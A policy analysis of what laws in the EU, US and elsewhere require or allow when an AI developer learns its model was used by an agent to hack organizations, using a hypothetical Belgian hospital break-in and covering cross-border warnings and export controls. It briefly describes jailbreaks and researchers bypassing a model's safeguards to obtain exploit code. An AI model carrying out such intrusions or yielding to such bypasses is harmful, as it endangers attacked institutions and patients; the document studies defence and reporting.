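Suppose that in December 2026 a customer of a Californian AI developer uses an agent running on the developer's model to break into a large hospital in Belgium. The agent gets in through a previously unknown flaw in the hospital's remote-access software. The attacker chooses the target and approves the theft of patient records, and the agent does the rest. Nobody breaks into the developer's systems, but its logs contain the commands, the account details and the names of 11 other hospitals that the agent scanned. The developer's staff confirm the misuse at noon on Monday, and the hospital notices the break-in at noon on Wednesday.

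| Who | Law | Duty to report? | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | NIS 2 | Yes, assuming the theft counts as significant | Thursday noon | Belgium's national CSIRT |
| Maker of the remote-access software | Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, once it learns that the flaw is being exploited | 24 hours after it learns | A designated CSIRT and ENISA |
| Developer | NIS 2 | No, because the attack didn't affect its own services | – | – |
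| Developer | Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not | – | – |
| Developer | AI Act | Arguable | Saturday noon, if it has signed the code | AI Office |
| Developer | SB 53 | Almost certainly not | – | – |
| Developer | RAISE Act | Not yet in force, and probably not afterwards | – | – |

The AI Act is the hardest to apply. The code of practice gives cyberattacks as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which seems to cover this attack. But the act defines a serious incident by its results, and lawyers could disagree about whether stolen records are serious enough. If the attack had also shut down the hospital, they could disagree about whether the disruption was "irreversible" if staff restored the systems a week later.

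If the attack caused a death, it would clearly be reportable under the AI Act, and a signatory to the EU's code of practice would have ten days to report it. It might still not be reportable in California, because the model did what its user wanted and nobody lost control of it. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger wouldn't change that, since it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

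So the Belgian CSIRT may not hear of the attack until Thursday, and then only about one hospital, although the developer has known since Monday that the agent also scanned 11 other hospitals. No law requires anyone to name them to the CSIRT, and the first hospital can't because it has never seen the developer's logs.

The developer can get some of the information to a national cyber incident team (CSIRT) sooner by telling the software maker which flaw the agent used. The maker must notify a CSIRT within 24 hours of having reliable evidence that the flaw was exploited. The developer can also report to the CSIRT directly, since NIS 2 allows voluntary reports from anyone, although data-protection law may limit what the developer can include.

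An American hospital would have fewer duties. Without CIRCIA, it would have to report stolen patient data under the health privacy law HIPAA, but it wouldn't have to tell CISA anything. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) advises hospitals to plan for both laws' deadlines.

### Would a CSIRT hear in time?

Reports under the AI laws help a CSIRT only if the regulator passes them on. Cal OES may send them to the federal government or to state agencies, but it doesn't have to, and SB 53 doesn't mention foreign governments. Cal OES must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sending any. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which is broader. Neither state sets a deadline for forwarding reports.

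Some of the offices that receive developers' reports work more closely with cyber responders than others. California publishes the SB 53 provisions on the page for Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so the state's cyber analysts may see a report early. New York chose a financial regulator, which could work well for attacks on banks, as South Korea's experience with ARTEX suggests, but an attack on a hospital in Belgium would be further from the regulator's usual work.

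Even a promptly forwarded report might give a CSIRT little to search for. Both states require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. They don't require the victims' names or the attackers' addresses or methods.

California's 15-day deadline is also long for early warning. South Korea sent out its first list of addresses less than two weeks into the bank attacks, before a developer that discovered such a campaign on its first day would have had to report it. Developers can report sooner, and New York's 72-hour deadline is much better. The 72 hours also start when a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company can't wait for its lawyers to reach a formal conclusion.

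Under the New York law, a large developer must give the state three contacts who are responsible for answering questions about the law from the state office or other government bodies. The state won't publish the list, but a CSIRT that finds a model's name in a victim's logs could ask the office to put it in touch with the developer's contacts.

According to the European Commission, the Cyber Resilience Act allows the first CSIRT that receives a notification to delay passing it to the others in exceptional circumstances. The first CSIRT's own staff will still have read the notification.

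### Should developers have to report serious misuse?

The main reason to require reports is that the developer may be the only one who knows about an incident. When Anthropic contacted two of the organizations whose systems its models had entered during tests, neither had noticed. The Institute for Law & AI argues that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events, and that governments know far less about the technology than the companies do. Mandatory reports would narrow that gap and give both sides real cases to argue from. They would also keep companies that report from looking worse than competitors that stay quiet.

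In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They expect other governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. In Washington, the president's AI task force has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), but it had adopted no rule by mid-November.

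One objection is that CSIRTs would receive too many weak reports. A duty to report every flag would be useless, since nearly all the flags in the earlier misuse-detector example were false. If that developer reported only accounts still flagged after both reviews, it would send about six reports a day, five of them real. That is still more than 2,000 a year from one company, so a CSIRT would need staff to read them. The comments on CIRCIA show how hard it is to set the right threshold. Many commenters asked CISA for a narrower scope and less burden, and that rule covers only the victims of attacks.

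Companies may also have their lawyers handle the reports. California's form requires a developer to explain why an incident qualifies, which amounts to conceding a legal point. In New York, a large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines encourage companies to file a report, but not necessarily a frank one. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, and New York lets a developer argue later that someone else was responsible for the harm. These protections should make lawyers somewhat less cautious, but they don't stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

 

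A legal duty to report could also make companies disclose less voluntarily. No law required Anthropic to search its old test records in July, and if the duty begins when a company discovers an incident, the company has a reason not to look. But voluntary disclosure has left large gaps. For example, Anthropic's public report on GTG-1002 did not include indicators of compromise.

These objections are strongest against a broad duty. A narrower duty could apply when a developer has good reason to believe that its model was used to enter an identifiable organization's systems. Within 24 hours, the developer would give the victim and a national CSIRT the target, the dates, the method and the names of any other organizations in the logs. It could explain to the AI regulator weeks later how its safeguards failed. Lawmakers could also bar regulators from using the first notice as grounds for a fine,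 which would remove much of a developer's reason to avoid looking for such attacks.

Such a duty would have helped the Belgian hospital's neighbors by Tuesday noon. It would have done less against ARTEX, because many of those attackers used DeepSeek's open-weight models. To cover more such attacks, the duty would also have to apply to companies that host open-weight models for paying customers.

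## What may an AI developer lawfully share?

In the Belgian hospital example, no law clearly requires the developer to tell anyone about the other 11 hospitals, but the developer can choose to. It can usually share technical facts such as targets, dates, methods and attackers' addresses. In the United States, a 2015 law protects companies that share such facts, although Congress has let it lapse at least twice. Sharing what customers typed is much riskier, because privacy laws and the developer's own contracts restrict it.

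### What the 2015 act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, such as a firewall rule that blocks an attack, with each other and with the US government. (People often call the act CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency CISA.) Sharing under the act is voluntary and doesn't replace a report that another law requires.

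The term "cyber threat indicator" covers more than "indicator of compromise" does. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines it as information "necessary to describe or identify" malicious reconnaissance, a method of defeating a security control, a vulnerability, the harm from an incident or certain other features of a threat. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the example of an internet address used to probe a company's website for an unpatched flaw. A victim's identity can sometimes qualify, so a developer could probably tell CISA which hospitals an agent had scanned.

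Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. In a phishing email, for example, it can usually keep the sender's address but usually has to remove the recipients' names. Either a person or a program can check for such information.

The act's text, in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2024), offers several protections in return:

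- Courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the act.
- Companies that exchange indicators for cybersecurity purposes don't violate antitrust law by doing so.
- Members of the public can't obtain the indicators through public-records requests.
- Regulators can't use the indicators to take action against a company's lawful activities, though they can draw on them when writing cybersecurity rules.

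The protection against lawsuits depends on who receives the information. It covers a developer that warns another company, or that reports to the government through CISA's email address, web form or automated system. A developer that goes to the FBI first doesn't get this protection, even if the FBI forwards the information to Homeland Security at once. A developer that wants to call the FBI can keep the protection by emailing the indicator to CISA first, because the act then also covers follow-up discussions of that indicator with other agencies.

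The act probably doesn't protect a report to the Belgian CSIRT. The act excludes foreign powers from the organizations companies can share with, and the U.S. Code's definition of a foreign power includes any part of a foreign government. That doesn't make the report illegal, but the developer would have to rely on other laws. An independent nonprofit such as JPCERT/CC might not count as a foreign power.

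### Would a developer's evidence qualify?

Congress wrote the act for network security, and it doesn't mention AI. The table applies the act's definitions to four things an AI developer might want to share. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

| Evidence | Is it a cyber threat indicator? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt log | Parts of it | Whether each part describes the attack |
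| Account name | Sometimes | Whether the recipient needs it to find or stop the attacker |
| Jailbreak method | Probably, if an attacker used it for hacking | Whether the model's safeguards are a "security control" |
| Model version | Probably, in a description of an attack | Whether it is necessary to describe the threat |

According to the guidance, the act probably doesn't cover sharing the entire contents of a hacked computer's hard drive, and it might not cover sharing network logs in bulk. It would still cover sharing indicators taken from them. Similarly, the developer could share the command to scan 12 hospitals from a prompt log, but not the same customer's questions about a divorce. The guidance also calls for particular care with anything users have written, since it may contain medical or financial details.

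For account names, the closest example in the guidance is an employee's email account that an attacker has taken over to send phishing messages. Other companies need the exact address, because searching for all mail from that employer would produce too many false alarms. Another AI developer might need the email address an attacker used to register, but a hospital wouldn't, because the address never appears in its logs. The account name may also belong to an innocent customer whose key the attacker stole, as happened in the campaign Amazon described.

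The jailbreak is the hardest case. The act defines a security control as something that protects an information system against unauthorized attempts to harm it. This arguably covers a safeguard that stops a model from hacking hospitals, even though the safeguard runs on the developer's computers and protects somebody else's, but it doesn't cover a safeguard against offensive jokes. The act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, so the developer has a weaker argument for sharing the jailbreak if nobody has used it in an attack.

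The model version raises the fewest problems because it contains no personal data.

Michael Daniel, who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he recommends adding terms for problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. Someone who does this through ordinary accounts may only be breaking the terms of service, and the act doesn't treat that alone as a threat.

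### Lapses and short extensions

Congress gave the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 an expiry date because some members worried about the powers it created (Lawfare, 2025). The act expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days before a law of February 3 extended it to September 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, 2026). In early September, Congress extended it again, to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

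On December 8, three days before that deadline, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the act again. The bill would fund the government through March 19 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*), but Congress had not yet passed it.

A longer renewal has wide support. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal in a November 1 letter, and that the House version of the annual defense bill includes one. The Trump administration also wants a simple renewal. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a renewal because he first wants a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of a ten-year extension, to take over the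 committee in 2027, which should improve the extension's chances.

There is little evidence that the lapses stopped much sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that companies might become less willing to share without the act. But Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations that were new to sharing. He had noticed fewer alerts from CISA, which he blamed on staff and budget cuts. Many AI developers lack the agreements and routines that his alliance's members already had, so they may be among those most easily discouraged.

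The GTG-1002 case overlapped with the first lapse. Anthropic notified organizations shortly before the act expired and published its report the day after Congress revived it. No public evidence shows whether the lapse affected what Anthropic shared in between.

### What customers typed

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when a company can disclose its customers' communications. It covers services that carry messages, such as email, and services that store or process data for the public. An AI service seems to be the second kind, but for those services the law protects only content that the provider may not access for purposes other than storage or processing. If a developer's terms let it train models on customers' chats, those chats may fall outside the law. A developer could also argue that it is the intended recipient of a prompt and can therefore consent to its disclosure.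 Customers could reply that they use the service much as they use online documents, and expect the same privacy. Until courts settle the question, a cautious lawyer would assume that the law applies.

In an emergency, the law lets a provider give communications to a US government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. An agent disabling a hospital's equipment would probably create such a danger, but one copying bank records probably wouldn't. The law also allows disclosure when the customer consents or when disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's rights or property. The exception for rights and property could help a developer when an attacker is using its service with a stolen key.

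Under the 1986 law, a provider may give account details to another company quite freely, but needs an exception to give them to the US government. Without the 2015 act, a developer might therefore be able to send an attacker's email address to a competitor but not to CISA.

The 2015 act permits companies to share indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Mondaq's *CISA 2015 Congress Faces Sept 30 Deadline to Reauthorize Vital Cybersecurity* explains that this removed the risk of lawsuits under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which includes the Stored Communications Act. A lapse therefore matters more to an AI developer, whose evidence is mostly customers' content, than to a company that shares addresses from its own firewall. Even when the act is in force, its definition of an indicator ends with a general category that covers any other feature of a threat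 only if no other law prohibits its disclosure. The act therefore wouldn't override the Stored Communications Act for a prompt excerpt that fits only this category.

Contracts are a separate obstacle because the 2015 act doesn't override them or terms of service. A typical confidentiality clause allows disclosures required by law, but not voluntary warnings. It is unclear how a court would reconcile a customer's contract with the act's protection against lawsuits. Developers can avoid the problem by reserving the right in their terms to report evidence of attacks. This would also help them argue that customers had consented to disclosure under the 1986 law.

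Some business customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the developer doesn't store their prompts after answering them. If an attacker uses such an account, the developer may have only a classifier's alert and billing records. It could still warn the target if its software extracted the target's name while processing the request and the contract allowed the developer to keep that name.

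### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to developers that offer their services to people in the EU, wherever they are based. It covers any information about an identifiable person, which can include an IP address. A developer needs a legal basis to share such data, and the most likely one is "legitimate interests". To rely on this basis, the developer must have a genuine interest, need to share the data to serve that interest, and check that the person's rights don't outweigh it.

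The GDPR's introductory text recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is "strictly necessary and proportionate". It mentions CSIRTs but not AI developers. Developers can still rely on legitimate interests because the rule also covers third parties' interests, such as those of a hospital under attack. The introductory text also treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest.

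Data minimization, another GDPR principle, requires the developer to share no more personal data than the purpose requires. For the 11 Belgian hospitals, the developer would need to share only their names, the dates, the method and the address of the attacker's server. Only the address is likely to be personal data, and sharing it is easy to justify because the hospitals have to search for it. Sharing the attacker's full chat history would be much harder to justify. It might also contain other people's details or health information, for which the GDPR has stricter rules.

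Personal data can leave the EU only under certain conditions. The EU has an arrangement that lets certified American companies receive it, but CISA can't join because it is a government agency. A developer's European office would need another legal ground to send CISA an account holder's name, such as an important public interest that European law recognizes. It is simpler to give the name to a European authority and send CISA only the technical facts.

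### Sharing with competitors

Companies worry about competition law because exchanging information can help rivals coordinate. In the United States the risk is small for warnings about attacks. The 2015 act exempts them while it is in force. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and that statement doesn't expire with the act.

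The exemption doesn't cover price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. If several AI developers agreed to refuse service to a reseller, the agreement could look like a boycott. They would be safer sharing the evidence and letting each company decide for itself whether to cut the reseller off. A developer that warned its rivals about the hacking capabilities of an unreleased model could reveal its product plans. It could leave out the release date, or give the warning to a government body instead.

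The EU has no equivalent exemption. Its competition rules forbid agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can count as such an agreement. An attacker's address or a jailbreak prompt reveals almost nothing to a rival about prices or strategy, so sharing it carries little risk of breaking these rules. The NIS 2 directive encourages voluntary sharing of threat information between companies, but the sharing should still comply with competition and data protection law.

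### Surveillance without a warrant

People ask AI systems about illnesses, legal trouble and politics. American police generally need a judge's warrant to make a company hand over these conversations. But the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches limits the government, not private companies, so no judge is involved if a developer hands over conversations voluntarily. If developers did this whenever a detector flagged something, the government could read private conversations that it had no grounds to demand.

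Several features of the 2015 act strengthen this objection. Homeland Security must automatically pass the indicators it receives through its sharing system to six other departments and offices, including the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence. They can use the indicators to investigate fraud, identity theft, espionage, theft of trade secrets and threats to life, as well as for cybersecurity. The act also protects companies that follow it from lawsuits, which leaves users with little recourse. Users may not even find out, because the act requires notice only to Americans whose personal information a federal agency shared in violation of the act.

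If a developer forwarded every flagged session to the government, most of the people affected would be innocent. In the earlier invented example, the government would receive about 50,000 harmless sessions a day. Security researchers and hired testers would be overrepresented among them, and some might stop using the developer's tools for legitimate work.

Sharing under the act is voluntary, and agencies may not demand indicators or make contracts depend on receiving them. But a developer that hopes for government contracts or lighter regulation might still find it hard to refuse an informal request.

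This is a strong case against sending chat logs in bulk, but a much weaker one against short warnings. A hospital can search its systems without knowing who typed the commands or what else that person discussed. If the police need the conversations, they can cite the warning when they ask a judge for a warrant. Getting the warrant takes longer, but the hospital can start its search in the meantime.

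### How well the safeguards work

Redaction works well for technical data. CISA's automated system uses the STIX format, whose separate fields for addresses and file fingerprints leave less room for personal details. Chats are much harder to redact. Software can remove names and phone numbers, but a person who mentions a rare disease and a small town may still be identifiable. For now, developers would do better to extract the few facts a recipient needs than to redact a whole conversation.

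The act already limits the purposes for which federal agencies can use indicators, and those limits still apply to information they obtained before the act expired. But the list of permitted purposes includes many ordinary criminal investigations. Congress could write a narrower list for anything that comes from AI conversations.

Inspectors general have examined the agencies' handling of indicators every two years for a decade, and the Congressional Research Service says that recent reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the act. That is reassuring, but the existing system mainly distributes technical indicators from government agencies, so the reviews are little help in predicting how it would handle chat logs. The inspectors also review agencies, not developers, so they might not notice if a company reported too many innocent customers. An outside auditor could check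 a sample of each developer's reports.

Encryption can let two organizations compare lists without showing them to each other. Suppose a CSIRT has a list of attackers' addresses and a developer has a list of addresses that have used its service. Each side converts every address *x* on its list into a number *H*(*x*) and raises it to a secret power, *a* for the developer and *b* for the CSIRT. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. An address on both lists produces the same final number, *H*(*x*)^(*ab*), whichever power came first. Neither side can read the other's remaining addresses, because reversing the calculation without the other's secret power is practically impossible.

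This technique, called private set intersection, is ready for use, and web browsers use related methods to check whether a password has leaked. The developer would still have to limit the length of the CSIRT's list, since a CSIRT that submitted every possible address would learn every address in the developer's records. The method also finds only exact matches, so a search for an attacker's prompt would miss a reworded version. Programs can analyze whole conversations without decrypting them, but this takes far more computing power and is still mainly a research subject. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and research funders to invest in privacy-preserving technology, though their proposal concerns systems for identifying AI agents, not sharing chat logs.

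## How do warnings cross borders, and who is left out?

An American AI developer can warn a victim abroad directly, ask the US government to tell a partner agency, or give the warning to one national CSIRT that contacts another. A warning can stall on any of these routes, usually because whoever holds it doesn't know whom to contact or lacks permission to forward it. Well-connected countries have several chances to receive a warning, but a country with a small or isolated national team may receive none. Deep distrust on both sides also weakens the links to China, whose open-weight models many attackers use.

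### Three routes to a lender in Seoul

Suppose an AI developer in California finds that an agent using its model has broken into a small lender in Seoul. The organizations that would handle this hypothetical case are real.

The developer can write to the lender, but it is already Saturday morning in Seoul, and a small company may have nobody reading its security mailbox. Anyone who does open the message may mistake it for phishing, because it is an unexpected foreign email about a break-in. Anthropic sent notices to three organizations in July 2026 and had reached only two of them three days later. The lender could check the message with South Korea's KISA, and the developer can make that easier by sending KISA a copy.

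The developer can also report to CISA and rely on it to tell the South Korean government. In 2023 CISA signed a memorandum with South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) on sharing threat information. But private companies get help from KISA, which Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes as the national CERT, with a 24-hour response system. If CISA uses its agreement with the NIS, the NIS has to pass the warning to KISA. CISA could avoid that step by calling KISA itself.

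The third route starts with another country's team. If the same agent has attacked a company in Japan, the developer may already be talking to JPCERT/CC, which can call KISA. This route fails if the developer gives JPCERT/CC only the Japanese part of the evidence, or asks it not to share the rest.

Every extra handoff is another chance to lose the warning. In a hypothetical case, each handoff between organizations might work 80% of the time and a direct email to the lender half the time.

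| Route | Handoffs | Chance that the lender gets the warning and believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to lender | 1 | 50% |
| Developer to CISA, NIS, KISA, lender | 4 | 41% |
| Developer to JPCERT/CC, KISA, lender | 3 | 51% |
| All three at once | – | 83% |

The last figure accounts for two of the routes sharing the final step from KISA to the lender. None of the routes is reliable alone, so a developer should normally use more than one. Putting the same reference number on every copy of the warning would keep the lender from treating one break-in as three.

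### The networks between national teams

A CSIRT that needs a counterpart in another country usually finds one through a network. The main networks differ a good deal in what they can do with a warning.

| Network | Members | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST | More than 700 teams in over 100 countries, including company teams | Contacts, threat data, common standards such as the Traffic Light Protocol |
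| EU CSIRTs Network | National CSIRTs of the EU countries, and CERT-EU | Technical details of incidents, threats and flaws |
| EU-CyCLONe | The EU countries' cyber crisis authorities, and in some cases the European Commission | Assessments of a large incident and its effects, for political leaders |
| APCERT | More than 30 teams in Asia and the Pacific, including those of China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India | Contacts, incident information, joint exercises |
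| Five Eyes | Cyber and intelligence agencies of five countries | Classified intelligence, joint public advice |

FIRST mainly helps a team find the right person quickly. It doesn't verify warnings or decide who should get them. To join, a team must pay fees and have existing members vouch for it, though a fellowship program helps some teams from poorer countries join.

The two EU networks divide the work. If an agent attacked hospitals in Belgium and France, the two national teams could compare addresses and methods in the CSIRTs Network. EU-CyCLONe would step in if the attacks amounted to a large-scale incident. The NIS 2 directive defines this as an incident that overwhelms a single country or significantly affects at least two. An agent that works on thirty targets at once could cause such an incident within hours. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, staffs both networks.

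JPCERT/CC runs APCERT's secretariat, and APCERT's members practice together every year. Through APCERT, a warning can reach the Singaporean or Indian team even if neither government has an agreement with the developer. The Five Eyes agencies share far more than the other networks do, but only among their five countries. Outsiders get what the agencies choose to publish, such as their June statement on AI.

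Membership doesn't guarantee fast warnings. JPCERT/CC named ARTEX in a public alert 18 days after South Korean media did. The two countries' teams know each other well, so JPCERT/CC may have heard about the tool much earlier and waited to name it publicly until it had evidence from the Japanese cases, which could have involved different attackers. It is unclear whether KISA sent JPCERT/CC the addresses it gave to South Korean companies on October 2. If it did not, Japanese companies lost a chance to search for them.

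Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry that defenses built around national and sectoral "silos" may not suit attacks that hit many countries at once. If thirty targets are spread over ten countries, each national team sees three break-ins on average, which may not seem unusual for a week. A developer whose model the attackers used could see all thirty.

In July 2026 the European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the plan aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create regular procedures for secure access to them. That should help more with warnings about what models can do than with warnings about attacks already under way.

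### Permission, secrecy and small teams

Intelligence agencies follow a rule that the recipient of a secret may not pass it to a third party without the consent of the agency that supplied it. If British intelligence tells the NSA that an AI agent is attacking a lender in Seoul, the NSA has to ask the British before it tells the South Koreans. The rule protects sources, and agencies would share much less without it, but getting consent can take longer than the attack.

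Classification is also a problem, because the lender's staff have no security clearance. Agencies can write a short unclassified version of the warning, known as a tear line, that leaves out how they learned of the attack. For example, "Check your broker service for logins from this address since Tuesday" reveals little about the source. Sharing is faster if an analyst writes the tear line along with the secret report, before anyone asks for it.

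A developer's evidence is normally unclassified, but a Traffic Light Protocol label can delay sharing much as classification does. AMBER usually doesn't allow the recipient to share a warning with a foreign CSIRT. A developer that sends CISA an AMBER warning may assume that CISA will call KISA, while CISA waits for permission to do so. The developer can prevent this by adding one sentence to the warning: "You may share this with the national CSIRT of any country that has a victim."

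Permission to share a warning is little help if nobody can act on it. A poorer country's team may have only a few staff, who work office hours, and little power to make an internet provider identify a customer. It may not know whom to call at a bank or water company. If it has no software to read STIX records, it can't use a feed of them. An email that names the victim, describes one urgent step and gives a telephone number would help more. A stronger team in the region could also phone the victim, if the two teams have agreed to this beforehand.

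Rich countries' offers of help on AI security haven't been aimed at these teams. In April 2026 Britain said it would work with "middle powers". ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* names France, Germany and Canada, all of which already have capable cyber agencies. Britain also promised to publish advice on evaluating AI models, but a country that struggles to staff a CSIRT is unlikely to have anyone to run the evaluations. For now, such countries depend largely on public alerts, which in the case of ARTEX came more than a month after the first misuse.

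### Which governments have agreements with developers?

Several governments have signed agreements with AI developers to try to get information more directly. These agreements cover what models can do more than they cover attacks in progress.

| Government | Company | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | OpenAI | July 2025 | Possible new program for sharing technical information on capabilities and risks |
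| Britain | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Information on capabilities and "emerging security risks"; ways to find and fix threats at scale |
| South Korea | Anthropic | June 2026 | "Exchanging information on AI-enabled cyber threats" |
| EU | OpenAI and Anthropic | By September 2026 | Access to models for ENISA |

Britain's agreements are the most detailed. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from the British science and technology department, states that cooperation "may include" an information-sharing program, which commits OpenAI to very little. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is firmer. Under this three-year agreement, Google DeepMind "will deepen" its exchange of technical information with AISI and give AISI priority access to its models.

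Neither text is legally binding. Neither mentions the NCSC, so a warning sent to AISI would have to be passed on again to reach the people who contact victims. The Google DeepMind text also rules out sharing personal data without a separate agreement, so the company could describe an attacker's methods under the memorandum but would need another basis for sending the account holder's name. Britain also signed a memorandum with Anthropic in 2025, which ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* describes as mainly about using Claude in public services.

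South Korea's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to covering warnings. In May 2026, South Korean officials asked Anthropic for information that would help them prepare for disclosures of software flaws, according to MLex's *Anthropic, South Korea explore cooperation on AI safety, cyber risks* (2026). Digital Today reports that the National Intelligence Service, the Korea Internet & Security Agency and the Financial Services Commission all attended that meeting. In June, the science ministry and Anthropic signed a memorandum that Anthropic (2026) says includes exchanging information on AI-enabled cyber threats. The ministry says it also covers analyzing how AI affects attack and defense, and testing autonomous agents (Digital Today, 2026).

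The bank attacks that began about three months later were the kind of case this agreement suited, because the ministry that had signed it was distributing the attacker's addresses and Anthropic may have had the attacker's requests to Claude in its logs. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic noticed any such requests or told the ministry about them.

Other arrangements deal less directly with current attacks. Anthropic's 2025 memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute covers model evaluation. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement with Britain under which the two countries' AI institutes aim to share information on new capabilities and risks. Australia could then receive a warning about a capability based on a test it hadn't run, if the developer's agreement with Britain's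 AISI allowed the results to be shared.

The EU has concentrated on getting access to the models. IAPP reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model and began contacting member states, saying it wanted to help defend institutions, utilities and other infrastructure. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. ENISA can use these models to look for flaws and judge what attackers might soon be able to do, but it can't see what other customers are doing with them.

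The US government has obtained more. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to notify it quickly of significant misuse patterns and to send it threat reports before publishing them. A Commerce Department letter quoted in Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) refers to a commitment to disclose any malicious activity involving the Fable or Mythos models. American officials may therefore learn of an attack on a South Korean bank before South Korea does, which makes their willingness to pass on the warning more important.

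### The US bar on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic made those promises to end a dispute that had cut off foreign defenders. On June 2, 2026, it expanded Project Glasswing, its program for defenders, from about 50 organizations to around 150 in 15 countries. The Korea Times (2026) reported that KISA was one of the new members. The EU had also negotiated access for ENISA. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to selected Glasswing partners.

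Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it was broader than the ban on foreign sales described by The Record and other news outlets. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models off for everyone because it couldn't check customers' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

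The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials had reason to be careful, because a full bypass would have given attackers a very capable hacking tool. But Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, although anyone with access to the older models could repeat the test. More than 100 security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the order.

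The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept the earlier Mythos Preview, while Anthropic told ENISA that it would no longer get access. Anthropic seems to have had some freedom to decide which early users kept the preview, but it didn't publish its criteria. It is unclear whether KISA kept the access it had just gained.

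On June 26 the government let some "trusted partners", all US organizations, use Mythos 5 again, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The government lifted the whole order on June 30, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed them with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

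The EU confirmed on September 10 that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026). That was 93 days after the model's release. If open-weight models catch up with it in four to seven months, ENISA missed between two fifths and three quarters of the time in which defenders had an advantage. The US order was in force for only 18 of those days, so most of the delay came after the US lifted it. ENISA's access to OpenAI's models presumably made up for part of the loss.

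As Anthropic describes it, the order restricted the use of the models but did not stop anyone from sending a warning. It could still have slowed a foreign CSIRT that used Fable to analyze attack logs, because the model became unavailable within hours. The Commerce Department has kept the right to reimpose the controls. A national team that relies on an American model therefore needs a substitute it can run on its own computers, such as GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face turned to in July.

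The German Marshall Fund's commentary proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over export controls on AI. Such a group might have obtained an exception for ENISA and other vetted defenders within days. It would not help KISA unless governments outside Europe could join too.

### Can a warning reach Chinese developers?

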